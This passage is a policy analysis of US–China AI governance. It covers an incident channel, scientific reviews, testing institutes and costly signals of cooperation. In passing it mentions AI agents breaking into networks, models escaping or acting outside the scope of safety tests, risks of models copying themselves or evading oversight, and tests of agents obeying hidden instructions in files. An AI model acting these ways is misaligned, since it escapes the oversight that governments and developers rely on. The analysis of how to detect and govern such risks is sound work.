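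The United States and China are both suspicious of talk about AI safety. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. Chinese officials and state media treated a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as fearmongering meant to keep America ahead. Both governments softened their language before the summit.

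### Shared criteria or a habit of talking

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raises a serious objection to the channel: the two governments have no shared criteria for using it. If American officials report every escape from a test and Chinese officials report only accidents that cause damage abroad, Washington will think that Beijing is hiding things and Beijing will think that American laboratories are out of control, even if both are acting honestly. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that the two sides cannot coordinate unless they agree on what a major risk is.

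In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI emergency. All three work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that has long promoted crisis communications. Experience supports them, because a telephone link is useless if one side won't answer. The two countries already had a defence telephone link in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, but the Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the shootdown.

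Journalists have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That was a teleprinter line, which the two governments agreed to install in June 1963 because diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Their agreement specified the route and equipment but not the occasions for using the line. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. This suggests that a channel can be useful without agreed criteria for using it.

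But the comparison also supports LaRoche. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and in 1963 the two governments controlled their own weapons. Private companies run most frontier models and may take weeks to discover what an agent has done. An American president and a Soviet leader could judge for themselves when a crisis was grave enough for a message, but a duty officer with an ambiguous report from a company needs more guidance.

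A government will report an accident if it expects silence to do it more harm than disclosure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI agent has accidentally broken into a foreign ministry's network. Disclosure would do 4 units of harm, because it is embarrassing and reveals something about the model's abilities. If the other side discovered the intrusion unaided and took it for an attack, the harm would be 100 units. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the expected harm from silence is 30 units, so the government sends a warning.

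For an accident that stays inside a laboratory, the chance might be only 1 percent. The expected loss from silence then falls to 1, so the government says nothing, even though the other country's developers may have the same flaw in their own models. Suppose, however, that each side judges the channel by how often the other uses it. If silence brings a 25 percent chance of losing a future warning worth 20, it adds 5 to the expected loss. The total is then 6, which is more than the expected loss of 4 from reporting, so the government reports the accident.

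A habit of exchanging warnings gives each government that additional reason not to stay silent. Shared criteria strengthen it, because a government can complain about a missing report only if both sides had agreed that such an incident should be reported. The two governments could start with a short list of obvious cases and a regular test message, then extend the list as each learns what the other considers worth reporting.

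### A club of two

The channel would cost very little money. Each side needs a secure connection, some interpreters and a few people who understand AI and can reach senior officials at any hour. The greater demand is candour about accidents. Both countries are capable of that, but neither can provide the channel alone.

The United States would probably learn more than China from equal candour about AI accidents, because Chinese developers disclose less. Chinese officials can already read about many American accidents in reports published by companies, journalists and outside investigators. China would benefit mainly from a prompt official explanation when an American model is involved in an incident, which could keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack and responding.

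The United States proposed the channel, put a cabinet member in charge of it and set out an agenda for the talks. This is a larger contribution than it made to the UN scientific panel, which it opposed. But it has not required its developers to provide the information the channel would carry. China quickly accepted the proposal and endorsed almost identical terms, but it has not publicly accepted the exchange on testing or shown that it would report an accident in a Chinese laboratory. Neither government is known to have opened the channel or sent a warning through it.

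The warnings would be a club good with two members, since the published terms do not oblige the two governments to pass them on. Australia would have no right to hear through this channel about another intrusion like the one into its health portal. In the invented example, neither government counted the harm to third countries.

A lower risk of war between the two powers is a global public good. If an American message keeps China from retaliating for an accident, every country benefits, including those that never learn of the message. The same would be true if a Chinese warning led American developers to fix a flaw in models that people use worldwide. The channel would help other countries less with accidents that threaten them but not the two powers. If an American or Chinese model damaged a hospital network in Kenya, the United States and China could comply fully with the agreed terms without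 telling the Kenyan government.

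## Whether the trap explains the cases

If the Kindleberger trap explains what has happened to frontier AI governance, countries should be going without goods that neither power supplies. Some of the six cases fit this prediction better than others.

| Case | Who could pay | United States | China | Who else, and what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Almost any rich government | Backed the first edition but not the second | Kept its panel seat, gave no known money | Britain pays. Evidence from inside companies is missing |
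| UN panel and Dialogue | Almost any large economy | Let the resolution through, then voted against the members | Voted in favour, gave no listed money | Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation pay. The same evidence is missing |
| Summits and testing institutes | Many could draft rules, but both powers have to apply them | Signed most texts, missed one joint test | Signed the vaguer texts, outside the network | Britain and Singapore lead tests, and the EU has binding rules. A common risk threshold is missing |
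| WAICO | China alone | Did not join | Proposed it and ratified first | 37 other founding members. A safety programme is missing |
| Three incidents of 2026 | The developers, who knew first | Required no warnings abroad, briefed Britain once | Little evidence either way | Companies, one victim and the EU. A duty to warn the country harmed is missing |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Only the two together | Proposed the channel | Accepted it | Nobody else can. A working line and agreed criteria are missing |

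Lack of money did not decide any of these cases. Where a few governments could pay for the whole public good, some did, so the world has two scientific reviews of AI, neither of which received a voluntary contribution from Washington or Beijing. The trap's prediction therefore fails for the reviews themselves. The prediction is more accurate for the evidence that reviews and warnings depend on, because each power could make its own developers disclose test results and accidents to the rest of the world, but neither does.

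The two powers also behave differently depending on which other countries take part. The United States did most in the incident channel, where no third country had a say, and was most hostile at the UN. China supported the UN with votes but put its main effort into WAICO.

In 1931, American dollars would have helped Austria as much as British pounds, so one lender could have replaced the other. But neither the United States nor China can supply the missing evidence about the other's unreleased AI models. Much of that evidence would therefore still be missing if leadership passed from Washington to Beijing.

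### Whether the United States is in decline

One premise of the trap is that an old leader is losing ground. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars disputed both whether American dominance was ending and whether stability depended on it (Cohen 2008, *International Political Economy*). Whether American dominance in AI is ending depends a good deal on how dominance is measured.

The American lead is clear when measured in time. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be probably the best open-weight model at its release but still short of the American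 frontier. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

The contest looks much closer on benchmark scores. According to MeriTalk's summary of Stanford's AI Index, the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent and also called that a record low. These figures must come from different measures, because 6 percent could not be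 a record low in June if the gap had been 2.7 percent in March.

Percentages can also make a lead look smaller than it is. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models of 2026 were on average eight points behind the best closed ones. The leading models had scored a little over 150 at the end of 2025, so the gap is roughly 5 percent, or four months. A government needs the figure in months to judge how much warning it has of a dangerous ability.

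The difference in resources is far larger. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China leads in research publications, patents and industrial robots, as MeriTalk notes, but these do not make up for a shortage of chips for training frontier models.

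Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute still make a case for American decline in an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They argue that a great power can manage two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but rarely all three. Debt and social spending forced Britain to retreat after the Second World War. The United States already spent more on interest than on defence in 2024, about $881 billion against $874 billion, and its ageing power grid limits the growth of data centres.

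Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, raises a different worry, that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open models. If so, the United States could keep the best models but lose much of its influence over which models other countries use.

Debt might one day stop the United States from paying for an AI race, but it does not explain why the country will not support a review that costs Britain less than £1 million per edition. In AI governance, the United States is more like the America of 1931, which was able to lead but unwilling, than the Britain of 1931, which was unable. The difference is that America was then the rising power and is now the established one. Nye feared this version of the trap in 2017. On that reading, the world can lack a leader without any transfer of power, and the Kindleberger trap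 describes the lack of leadership better than it explains it.

American officials treat the American lead in AI as a reason to talk. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" (The Star, *Bessent to CNBC*, 2026). *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that he also attributed Beijing's interest in guardrails to the American lead, and doubted that the talks would go the same way if China were that far ahead. Bessent had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, and an official of an exhausted power would not talk this way.

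The lead, which Epoch puts at about seven months on average, would also let American developers pause alone for that long before Chinese developers caught up. Trump has instead cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

The best remaining argument that decline matters is that a leader that fears losing its position may behave like one that has already lost it. The timing only partly supports this. On Bloomberg's figures, the gap narrowed sharply in mid-2026, more than a year after the United States refused to sign the Paris statement. Stanford's measure fits better, since it shows the two countries trading the lead from early 2025. But the change of president in January 2025 also fits the timing, and the cases cannot show whether that or fear of decline explains US behavior.

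### Whether China is unwilling or distrusted

Other governments' distrust partly explains China's absence from the Seoul summit and the testing network, although China seems to have had something to offer. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* credits the organisations in China's own AI safety network with advanced work on testing models. Its writer attended the closed meeting in Paris where China introduced that network.

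But China needed nobody's trust or permission to give money to the UN panel or to disclose what it knows about Chinese models. Such disclosures would have some value even to governments that distrust China. A foreign official might ignore a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, but would take more notice of a finding that it was dangerous, because Beijing would have little reason to make that up.

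Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, argues that in many respects Beijing takes the risks of AI more seriously than Washington does. It worries about cybersecurity, malicious use and social stability, and it has a formal framework for domestic AI that it offers as a model to trading partners. But on Rapley's account, Beijing will not slow its own developers because Americans are afraid of what American laboratories might build, since the United States is free to slow those laboratories itself.

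The most capable models are American, as were the models in the incidents of 2026, so Americans have most of the knowledge that other countries need. China therefore has less to disclose and is less able to lead on frontier safety, which weakens the charge that it is simply unwilling. This does not excuse silence about Chinese models, which are only months behind and which people all over the world can download. China is willing to lead on access to AI, but it has so far been unwilling to disclose much about AI's risks and lacks the trust it would need to take part in joint tests.

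### Rivalry, principle, companies and politics

The trap does not explain why a leader holds back. For AI there are at least four candidate explanations, and they make different predictions.

If security rivalry is the cause, each power should withhold whatever might strengthen the other, refuse limits on its armed forces, and still want a way to avoid an accidental war. The military summit in Spain, the lack of any known exchange of test results, and the agreement on an incident channel all fit this well. The Cairo Review's essay goes further, arguing that the American effort to contain Chinese AI has blocked an international safety regime, because no guardrails can be globally acceptable without China's government and companies. The timing weakens that claim somewhat, since the United States imposed its first sweeping controls on chips for China in October 2022 and both countries signed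 the warning at Bletchley thirteen months later. Rivalry did not prevent agreement on a general text, though it may have left less room for thresholds that would apply to particular models.

Rivalry is a poor explanation for the American vote against the UN panel's members. The panel cannot study military AI, has equal numbers of American and Chinese members, and publishes its reports, so the United States shares any advantage the panel offers China.

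Rivalry can even produce a public good. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found its hacking abilities significantly below those of the leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The US government has commercial and strategic reasons to publicise the shortcomings of Chinese models, but an African government considering one can still use the result.

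American officials say that global rules do harm, and they may believe it. If so, we would expect the United States to oppose any body that could grow into a regulator, whichever country benefits, and to accept work that is voluntary, technical or bilateral. That explanation fits the US record on multilateral bodies better than rivalry does. The United States opposed the UN panel and the Paris statement, signed the New Delhi text on "industry-led voluntary measures", stayed in the testing network and proposed a bilateral channel with China.

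Two decisions fit less well. The United States withdrew its name from the British-funded report, which makes no recommendations, and the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers, who have no regulatory power. At home, the White House also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Trump administration seems to object more to other governments having control over AI than to government control itself.

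The principled objection also challenges the trap's assumption that what is missing would benefit everyone. Roosevelt's refusal to stabilize the dollar in 1933 may have helped the American recovery, and a badly drafted global threshold could similarly hold back useful models without making dangerous ones safer. The objection is fair when applied to rules, whose value depends on their content, but it has little force against telling a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its computers.

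Companies' control of information may be a bigger obstacle than either government's intentions. If it is the main obstacle, the gaps should appear in evidence and warnings rather than in funding, and they should narrow where the law compels disclosure. The record fits both predictions. The two scientific reviews have money but little access to unreleased models. The European Commission, which enforces a reporting duty, received a report about one OpenAI incident while members of the US Congress were struggling to get answers about others.

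Ownership of the underlying hardware is becoming more concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But companies that own the chips do not necessarily know what a model did in a test. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the five, hold some of the most important test records.

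Still, companies can keep this knowledge to themselves only while governments let them. A government that can make a company withdraw a model can also make it warn Canberra. Company power explains why warnings arrive late, but not why Washington leaves the decision to the companies. Beijing's task would be harder in one respect, because it would have to collect reports from many more firms. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. However, Beijing already has rules that require such reports.

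Domestic politics is the last explanation to consider. In CFR's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby describes American policymakers as trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, three aims that conflict and have produced piecemeal measures. If this is right, policy should change with elections and after frightening events. It did change after the 2024 election, and the White House completed its voluntary hacking tests within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. But this explanation can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact, and it gives little basis for predicting which goods a government will provide.

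None of the four explanations covers every case. The American objection to global rules best explains the votes at the UN and the refusal in Paris. Rivalry better explains military AI and the lack of shared tests, while the companies' control of information better explains the late warnings. Domestic politics helps to explain the timing of American decisions. China's preference for goods that it can direct to its partners can be explained without any of these, by a rising power's ordinary wish to gain friends.

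### Cooperation without a leader

A different objection is that countries can cooperate without a leader. Robert Keohane (1984) made this argument in *After Hegemony*, when many American scholars expected their country's decline to bring disorder. He distinguished between creating and maintaining an international regime, which he defined as a set of principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge. A dominant country often helps to create a regime, but once it exists, governments can maintain it even in conditions too unfavourable for creating it. Keohane thought that countries could also create regimes without a dominant power, though not easily, if they shared important enough interests.

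Keohane recalled in *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016) that three decades earlier he had also predicted that American "egoism" would make the country less willing to invest in leadership.

The *International AI Safety Report* and the testing network support him. Both began while Washington was enthusiastic and have continued with less American help. But his argument about maintenance applies only to what already exists. The economic institutions he had in mind dated from decades of American dominance, whereas there has never been a common risk threshold for frontier models or a duty to warn foreign victims, and the US–China incident channel has only been agreed. Governments still have to create these, which is harder than maintaining existing institutions. Wang (2026) makes the related point in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* that the warm words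 the two presidents exchanged at the September summit will not last unless institutions put them into practice.

Snidal (1985) argues in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* that the decline of a dominant power may leave the world better off. He separates a "benevolent" version of the theory, in which the leader provides the good, from a "coercive" one, in which it makes others contribute. Both versions assume that the good is public and that countries cannot act collectively. If they are able to, a leader's decline can encourage them to share the work.

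Suppose a scientific review can have one or two volumes, each costing 10. The first is worth 30 to the world and the second 15, and countries benefit in proportion to the size of their economies. A dominant country with 60 percent of the world economy gains 18 from the first volume and 9 from the second. It pays for the first, for a net gain of 8, but not for the second, which would cost more than the country gained from it. The other countries are too small and too numerous to organise the second volume.

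Now suppose the world has three equal countries. Each gains 10 from the first volume and 5 from the second. If they split the cost of both, each pays 6.67 for benefits of 15 and ends up 8.33 ahead. The world gets two volumes instead of one, and the former leader is slightly better off than when it was dominant. This depends on the three reaching an agreement, but Germany, Japan and Spain have managed something like that for the UN panel.

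The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a larger historical example. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that it acts as the stabiliser that Kindleberger thought had to be a single country, with its leaders, finance ministers and central bankers managing crises together. This precedent is of limited help because the G7 includes the United States, and a group that shares leadership with the strongest country is very different from one that has to do without it.

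J. P. Singh, who studies AI policy at George Mason University, thinks the rest of the world is already cooperating. In *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (2026), he reports on his team's computer analysis of national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. The analysis groups the strategies by the topics their words suggest. EU countries cluster around an approach that balances competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around one that builds on existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both groups, and the World Bank's approach resembles that of many developing countries. Neither China nor the United States clusters with any other country. Singh concludes that governments are learning from one another, and that formal links are hardest to build when they involve the two powers.

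This is useful evidence that other countries aren't merely waiting for Washington or Beijing, but weaker evidence that they are cooperating. Keohane defines cooperation as governments adjusting their policies to one another's preferences, and distinguishes it from harmony, where each pursues its own interests and happens to suit the others. Two ministries can write similar strategies because they face similar problems, or because one copied the other, without either adjusting its policy to suit the other. The strategies are also mostly about economic growth, ethics and digital services, so a country can borrow from another's strategy without learning anything about the dangers of a new frontier model.

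Other countries can still contribute substantially by paying for reviews, developing tests and writing rules for their own markets. They can also examine open-weight models, which by Epoch's figures are about four months behind the closed frontier. Competent testers in London or Singapore can therefore study roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier, as long as developers, many of them Chinese, keep publishing their weights. A four-month delay leaves time to prepare for some dangers, but not for a flaw that attackers can exploit on the day of release.

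Other countries have limited power to govern frontier AI without the United States and China. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. A coalition of other countries would have no frontier developers of comparable size to restrain and few accidents of its own to report. Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. The EU can demand information from companies that want to sell there, but it has less power over research prototypes that they never offer for sale. No European or Asian government can give Beijing a credible explanation of an American accident on Washington's behalf.

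## What would signal an escape

Only the United States and China can supply the missing warnings and test results, so an escape from the Kindleberger trap would have to show in their actions. Their leaders' statements are a poor guide. On 24 September 2026, shortly before he met Xi Jinping in Washington, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). A day later the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The following Tuesday Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

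In November Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that he repeated his opposition to global rules for AI the same day.

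### Why costly acts tell more

A government that means to cooperate will sign a friendly communiqué, but so will one that only wants the credit. Suppose 30 of 100 governments are serious about cooperating. If all 100 sign, the chance that any one signatory is serious is still 30 percent. Now suppose 60 percent of the serious governments would report an embarrassing accident, but only 10 percent of the others would. Then 18 serious governments and 7 others would report one, so a government that reports has a 72 percent chance of being serious.

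In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs when it accepts an immediate loss it cannot recover, as when it reveals a flaw in one of its country's models. It ties its hands when it makes breaking its word more damaging later. A government that publishes a list of reportable accidents ties its hands. It loses almost nothing that day, but the other side can then complain about every listed accident that goes unreported.

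A government's effort shows that it is serious, but the result may still not be useful. China put real diplomatic effort into its cooperation organisation, which still has no safety programme. To be a good sign of escape, an action must therefore also give other countries an assessment, rule or warning that they lacked.

### Seven signs, from the most costly to the cheapest

The order of these signs is a judgement, and some could rank higher or lower. For example, a joint test of published models would require a much smaller sacrifice than one of unreleased models.

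| Sign | What would count | What would only look like it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real notification, made and answered | One government reports its own country's accident before the other finds it, and the other replies and acts | A test message, or notice of something already in the press | None known |
| Joint tests | Testers from both countries run the same tasks on American and Chinese models and publish the results | One country testing the other's published models | None known |
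| A duty to warn the country harmed | A law makes developers report, and their government passes the report on | A company's voluntary standard | China requires reports at home. Neither country requires warnings abroad |
| Safety research that a rival can use | One government pays for a method and publishes it, and the other country's developers adopt it | A gain in capability described as safety | Some American testing guidance is public. No known programme is meant for a rival |
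| Thresholds and technical staff for the channel | A published list of incidents, a deadline and experts on duty | A more senior official in charge | Nothing published |
| Support for one scientific assessment | Both governments fund or endorse the same review | Ordinary UN dues, or scientists serving as individuals | China endorses two reviews and the United States neither. Neither government is a known donor |
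| A frontier-safety text | Both sign the same text, with a limit that a developer could breach | A general call for human control | "Minimum guardrails", undefined |

A notification carries the most risk for the sender, who admits a failure, reveals something about what a model can do and cannot take the message back. One from Beijing would be the most informative, since outsiders know so little about accidents in Chinese laboratories, though they do happen. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, by Dylan Welch, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that had acted outside the intended scope of safety tests by late September. The two governments had not yet agreed on the notification channel, so neither can be faulted for not using it.

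The lack of any known accident notification is weaker evidence than the other blanks in the table, because governments might keep a notification secret for years. They could reduce this doubt by confirming that they had exchanged one, without describing the accident. Even then, a single message might be an isolated favour. One message from each government, about accidents the press had not discovered, would be much harder to dismiss.

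Joint tests could begin with models that anyone can download. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, calls for more scientists in the unofficial talks between the two countries and suggests a role for Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center. GCSP notes that almost no government disputes the danger of a model helping a terrorist to design a pathogen, but a test of that ability can itself produce dangerous knowledge. A safer first test would be whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction in a file, which Singapore's institute has already tested.

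American interest in such tests may grow. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected that Chinese models would soon be about as good as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 at finding software flaws. A secret weakness in a Chinese model's safeguards would then endanger American banks, giving the US government a selfish reason to help find it.

A legal duty to warn foreign victims would reveal nothing until something went wrong, but it would bind a government and probably its successors. It would also put the government in dispute with the country's own developers, who would face lawsuits over what they reported. Of these signs, it would have helped Australia most.

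Research is harder to interpret because developers in both countries already borrow from each other's published papers, so borrowing alone shows little about either government. A decision to fund safety work knowing that a rival would use it would be a clearer signal. Demand for such work may exist in China, since Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. A technical report from either company that named an American safety method and described what the company had changed would be better evidence of demand than these remarks.

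The two governments may have gone backwards on staffing. China's Foreign Ministry led its side of the 2024 talks in Geneva, but the science ministry, the internet regulator and the industry ministry also took part, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The American delegation included senior officials who worked on AI safety. No comparable list exists for the new channel. The two sides also haven't published agreed definitions of basic terms, such as what makes a model a frontier model. In July Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected them to try to settle such terms, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

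Jointly funding a scientific assessment would be very cheap. If the two governments had split Britain's last contract for the *International AI Safety Report*, each would have paid £360,000. It would be politically harder for Washington, which would have to reverse its position. But such assessments already have funders, and their writers would benefit more from test results for unreleased models, which the two governments would find harder to give than money.

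A joint text ranks last among these signals, though its content could make it a stronger one. In May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In the AI passages of the September agreement, they promised a dialogue and a channel but no protocol. A published protocol on how companies should guard their models against theft would be a stronger signal than another sentence about human control.

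### What the autumn proposals would supply

In September and October, several writers proposed arrangements that could produce some of these signs. The most ambitious proposal came from Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who had chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) starts from the distrust that makes restraint risky for either side. She thinks the two governments need to agree only on the catastrophes that neither wants, such as models that copy themselves, evade oversight or enable biological attacks. They would choose warning signs in advance, for example a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous ability developing faster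 than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching that ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that each side does better by complying.

This would supply mutual restraint, the hardest good to obtain. FATF offers some evidence that enforcement can work without trust. Since 1989 it has set standards and evaluated how well countries apply them, and large banks adjust their dealings with a country based on FATF's findings, according to FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*. A country that scores badly can therefore lose access to finance even if it distrusts its evaluators.

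The method depends on a heavy penalty, which nobody could easily impose on either power. Suppose secretly breaking the pact is worth 10 to a government. If the penalty for being caught is 30, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds one third. If the penalty is only 12, the chance has to exceed 83 percent. Banks can turn away a small economy at little loss, but not the United States or China. *Credibility Gap* (2019), from FDD, an American think tank critical of Beijing, objected that China was about to preside over FATF while its own record on financial crime was poor.

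Some signs are also easier to detect than others. Satellites can detect a new data centre, but only a company's internal records show how much of its research is done by AI. Wagman's pact would probably work best if it began with the signs outsiders can observe, though these may not be the earliest.

Y. Tony Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the Cold War hotline, the model for the incident channel, is a poor template for most AI risks because AI models spread far more widely than nuclear weapons. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February to a majority in September, and to about two thirds in developing countries. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but its figures support Yang's point that trouble may first appear far from Washington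 or Beijing. He wants a real early-warning system instead of a symbolic hotline.

Disease surveillance shows how an AI warning network could work. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. Similarly, an AI network would collect reports from testing institutes, security firms and victims, and alert all its members. It would supply the warnings that a channel between two governments leaves out, and middle-sized countries could pay for much of it.

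But a clinic can identify a virus without anybody's permission, whereas the developer of a closed model usually holds the only records of why it misbehaved. Without developers' cooperation, a network could warn a hospital in Kenya that an attack was under way but often couldn't explain the cause. Yang's approach therefore suits open-weight models best, since many laboratories can examine them independently. Reporting a threat can also hurt the country that does it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from the region within days. And the United States, having left the WHO, may not want to join an AI version.

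Welch's case at the German Marshall Fund is more modest. Writing just before the September summit, he expected little from it because earlier talks had produced mostly frustration. He still wanted the two governments to build channels before they needed them, as a basis for more serious coordination later. This is a sensible precaution that requires little, and within days the presidents had agreed to much of it. But governments can take credit for an agreement without building anything. Welch's argument gives no point at which an observer would conclude that the channels had failed, which is a reason to attach dates and thresholds to them.

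Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du also want limited cooperation, specifically to contain an AI cyber incident before it spreads through third countries, shared software and supply chains, which both countries want to do. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), they write that the United States has a security interest in such cooperation, which would not require it to trust China, share frontier models or slow down. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of Brookings prefer a technical exchange to anything like an arms control negotiation, according to a summary by PYMNTS.

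Such cooperation could produce notifications and shared testing methods, and it would protect countries outside the arrangement whenever it stopped an attack from spreading. However, Zhang and Du acknowledge that a shared interest may not be enough, because the developer that reports a failure alone bears the consequences. According to an article in China-US Focus, each government also first asks whether a cooperative step would help the other side. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment would help the rival's engineers as well as its security staff. The safest incidents to share are therefore those that reveal the least, and the cooperation would not include restraint.

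Zhang and Du's proposal is the most likely to produce a result soon, because it fits a channel both governments have already accepted and would not require either to slow its developers. Yang's proposal would do more for other countries, which could start on it without the United States or China. Wagman's would do the most if it worked, but nothing in the record of 2026 suggests that either government is ready to let outside findings halt work at its own laboratories.

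### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year | Staff and thresholds for the incident channel, or a military AI text that both publish |
| No public date | Next round of the US–China AI dialogue | Technical agencies among the participants |
| 3 January 2027 | Terms of the new US Congress begin | A bill requiring developers to report incidents, including those that harm other countries |
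| 10 January 2027 | The US–China trade truce expires | Whether AI talks continue if the truce lapses |
| May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue in New York | Whether American officials help to draft its "common understandings" |
| During 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | The risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul |
| From September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | Money or test results from either power for the scientific panel |

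The first opportunity is the Miami meeting, but trade may crowd out AI there. The two presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods and the future of the truce, according to AsiaOne. This will be their second meeting since they agreed on the channel, and if they again publish neither a list of incidents nor names, it will be reasonable to conclude that the channel is a low priority for both.

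The truce's expiry, which Ng dates to 10 January, is a different kind of test because the same officials handle trade and AI. Continuing AI talks during a new tariff dispute would be stronger evidence of commitment than holding them while relations are warm.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. They could pass a reporting duty, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. But committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. In July the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee could only send OpenAI questions about the break-in at Hugging Face. With a majority they can demand documents, and the Australian and Chinese governments will be able to read anything they publish.
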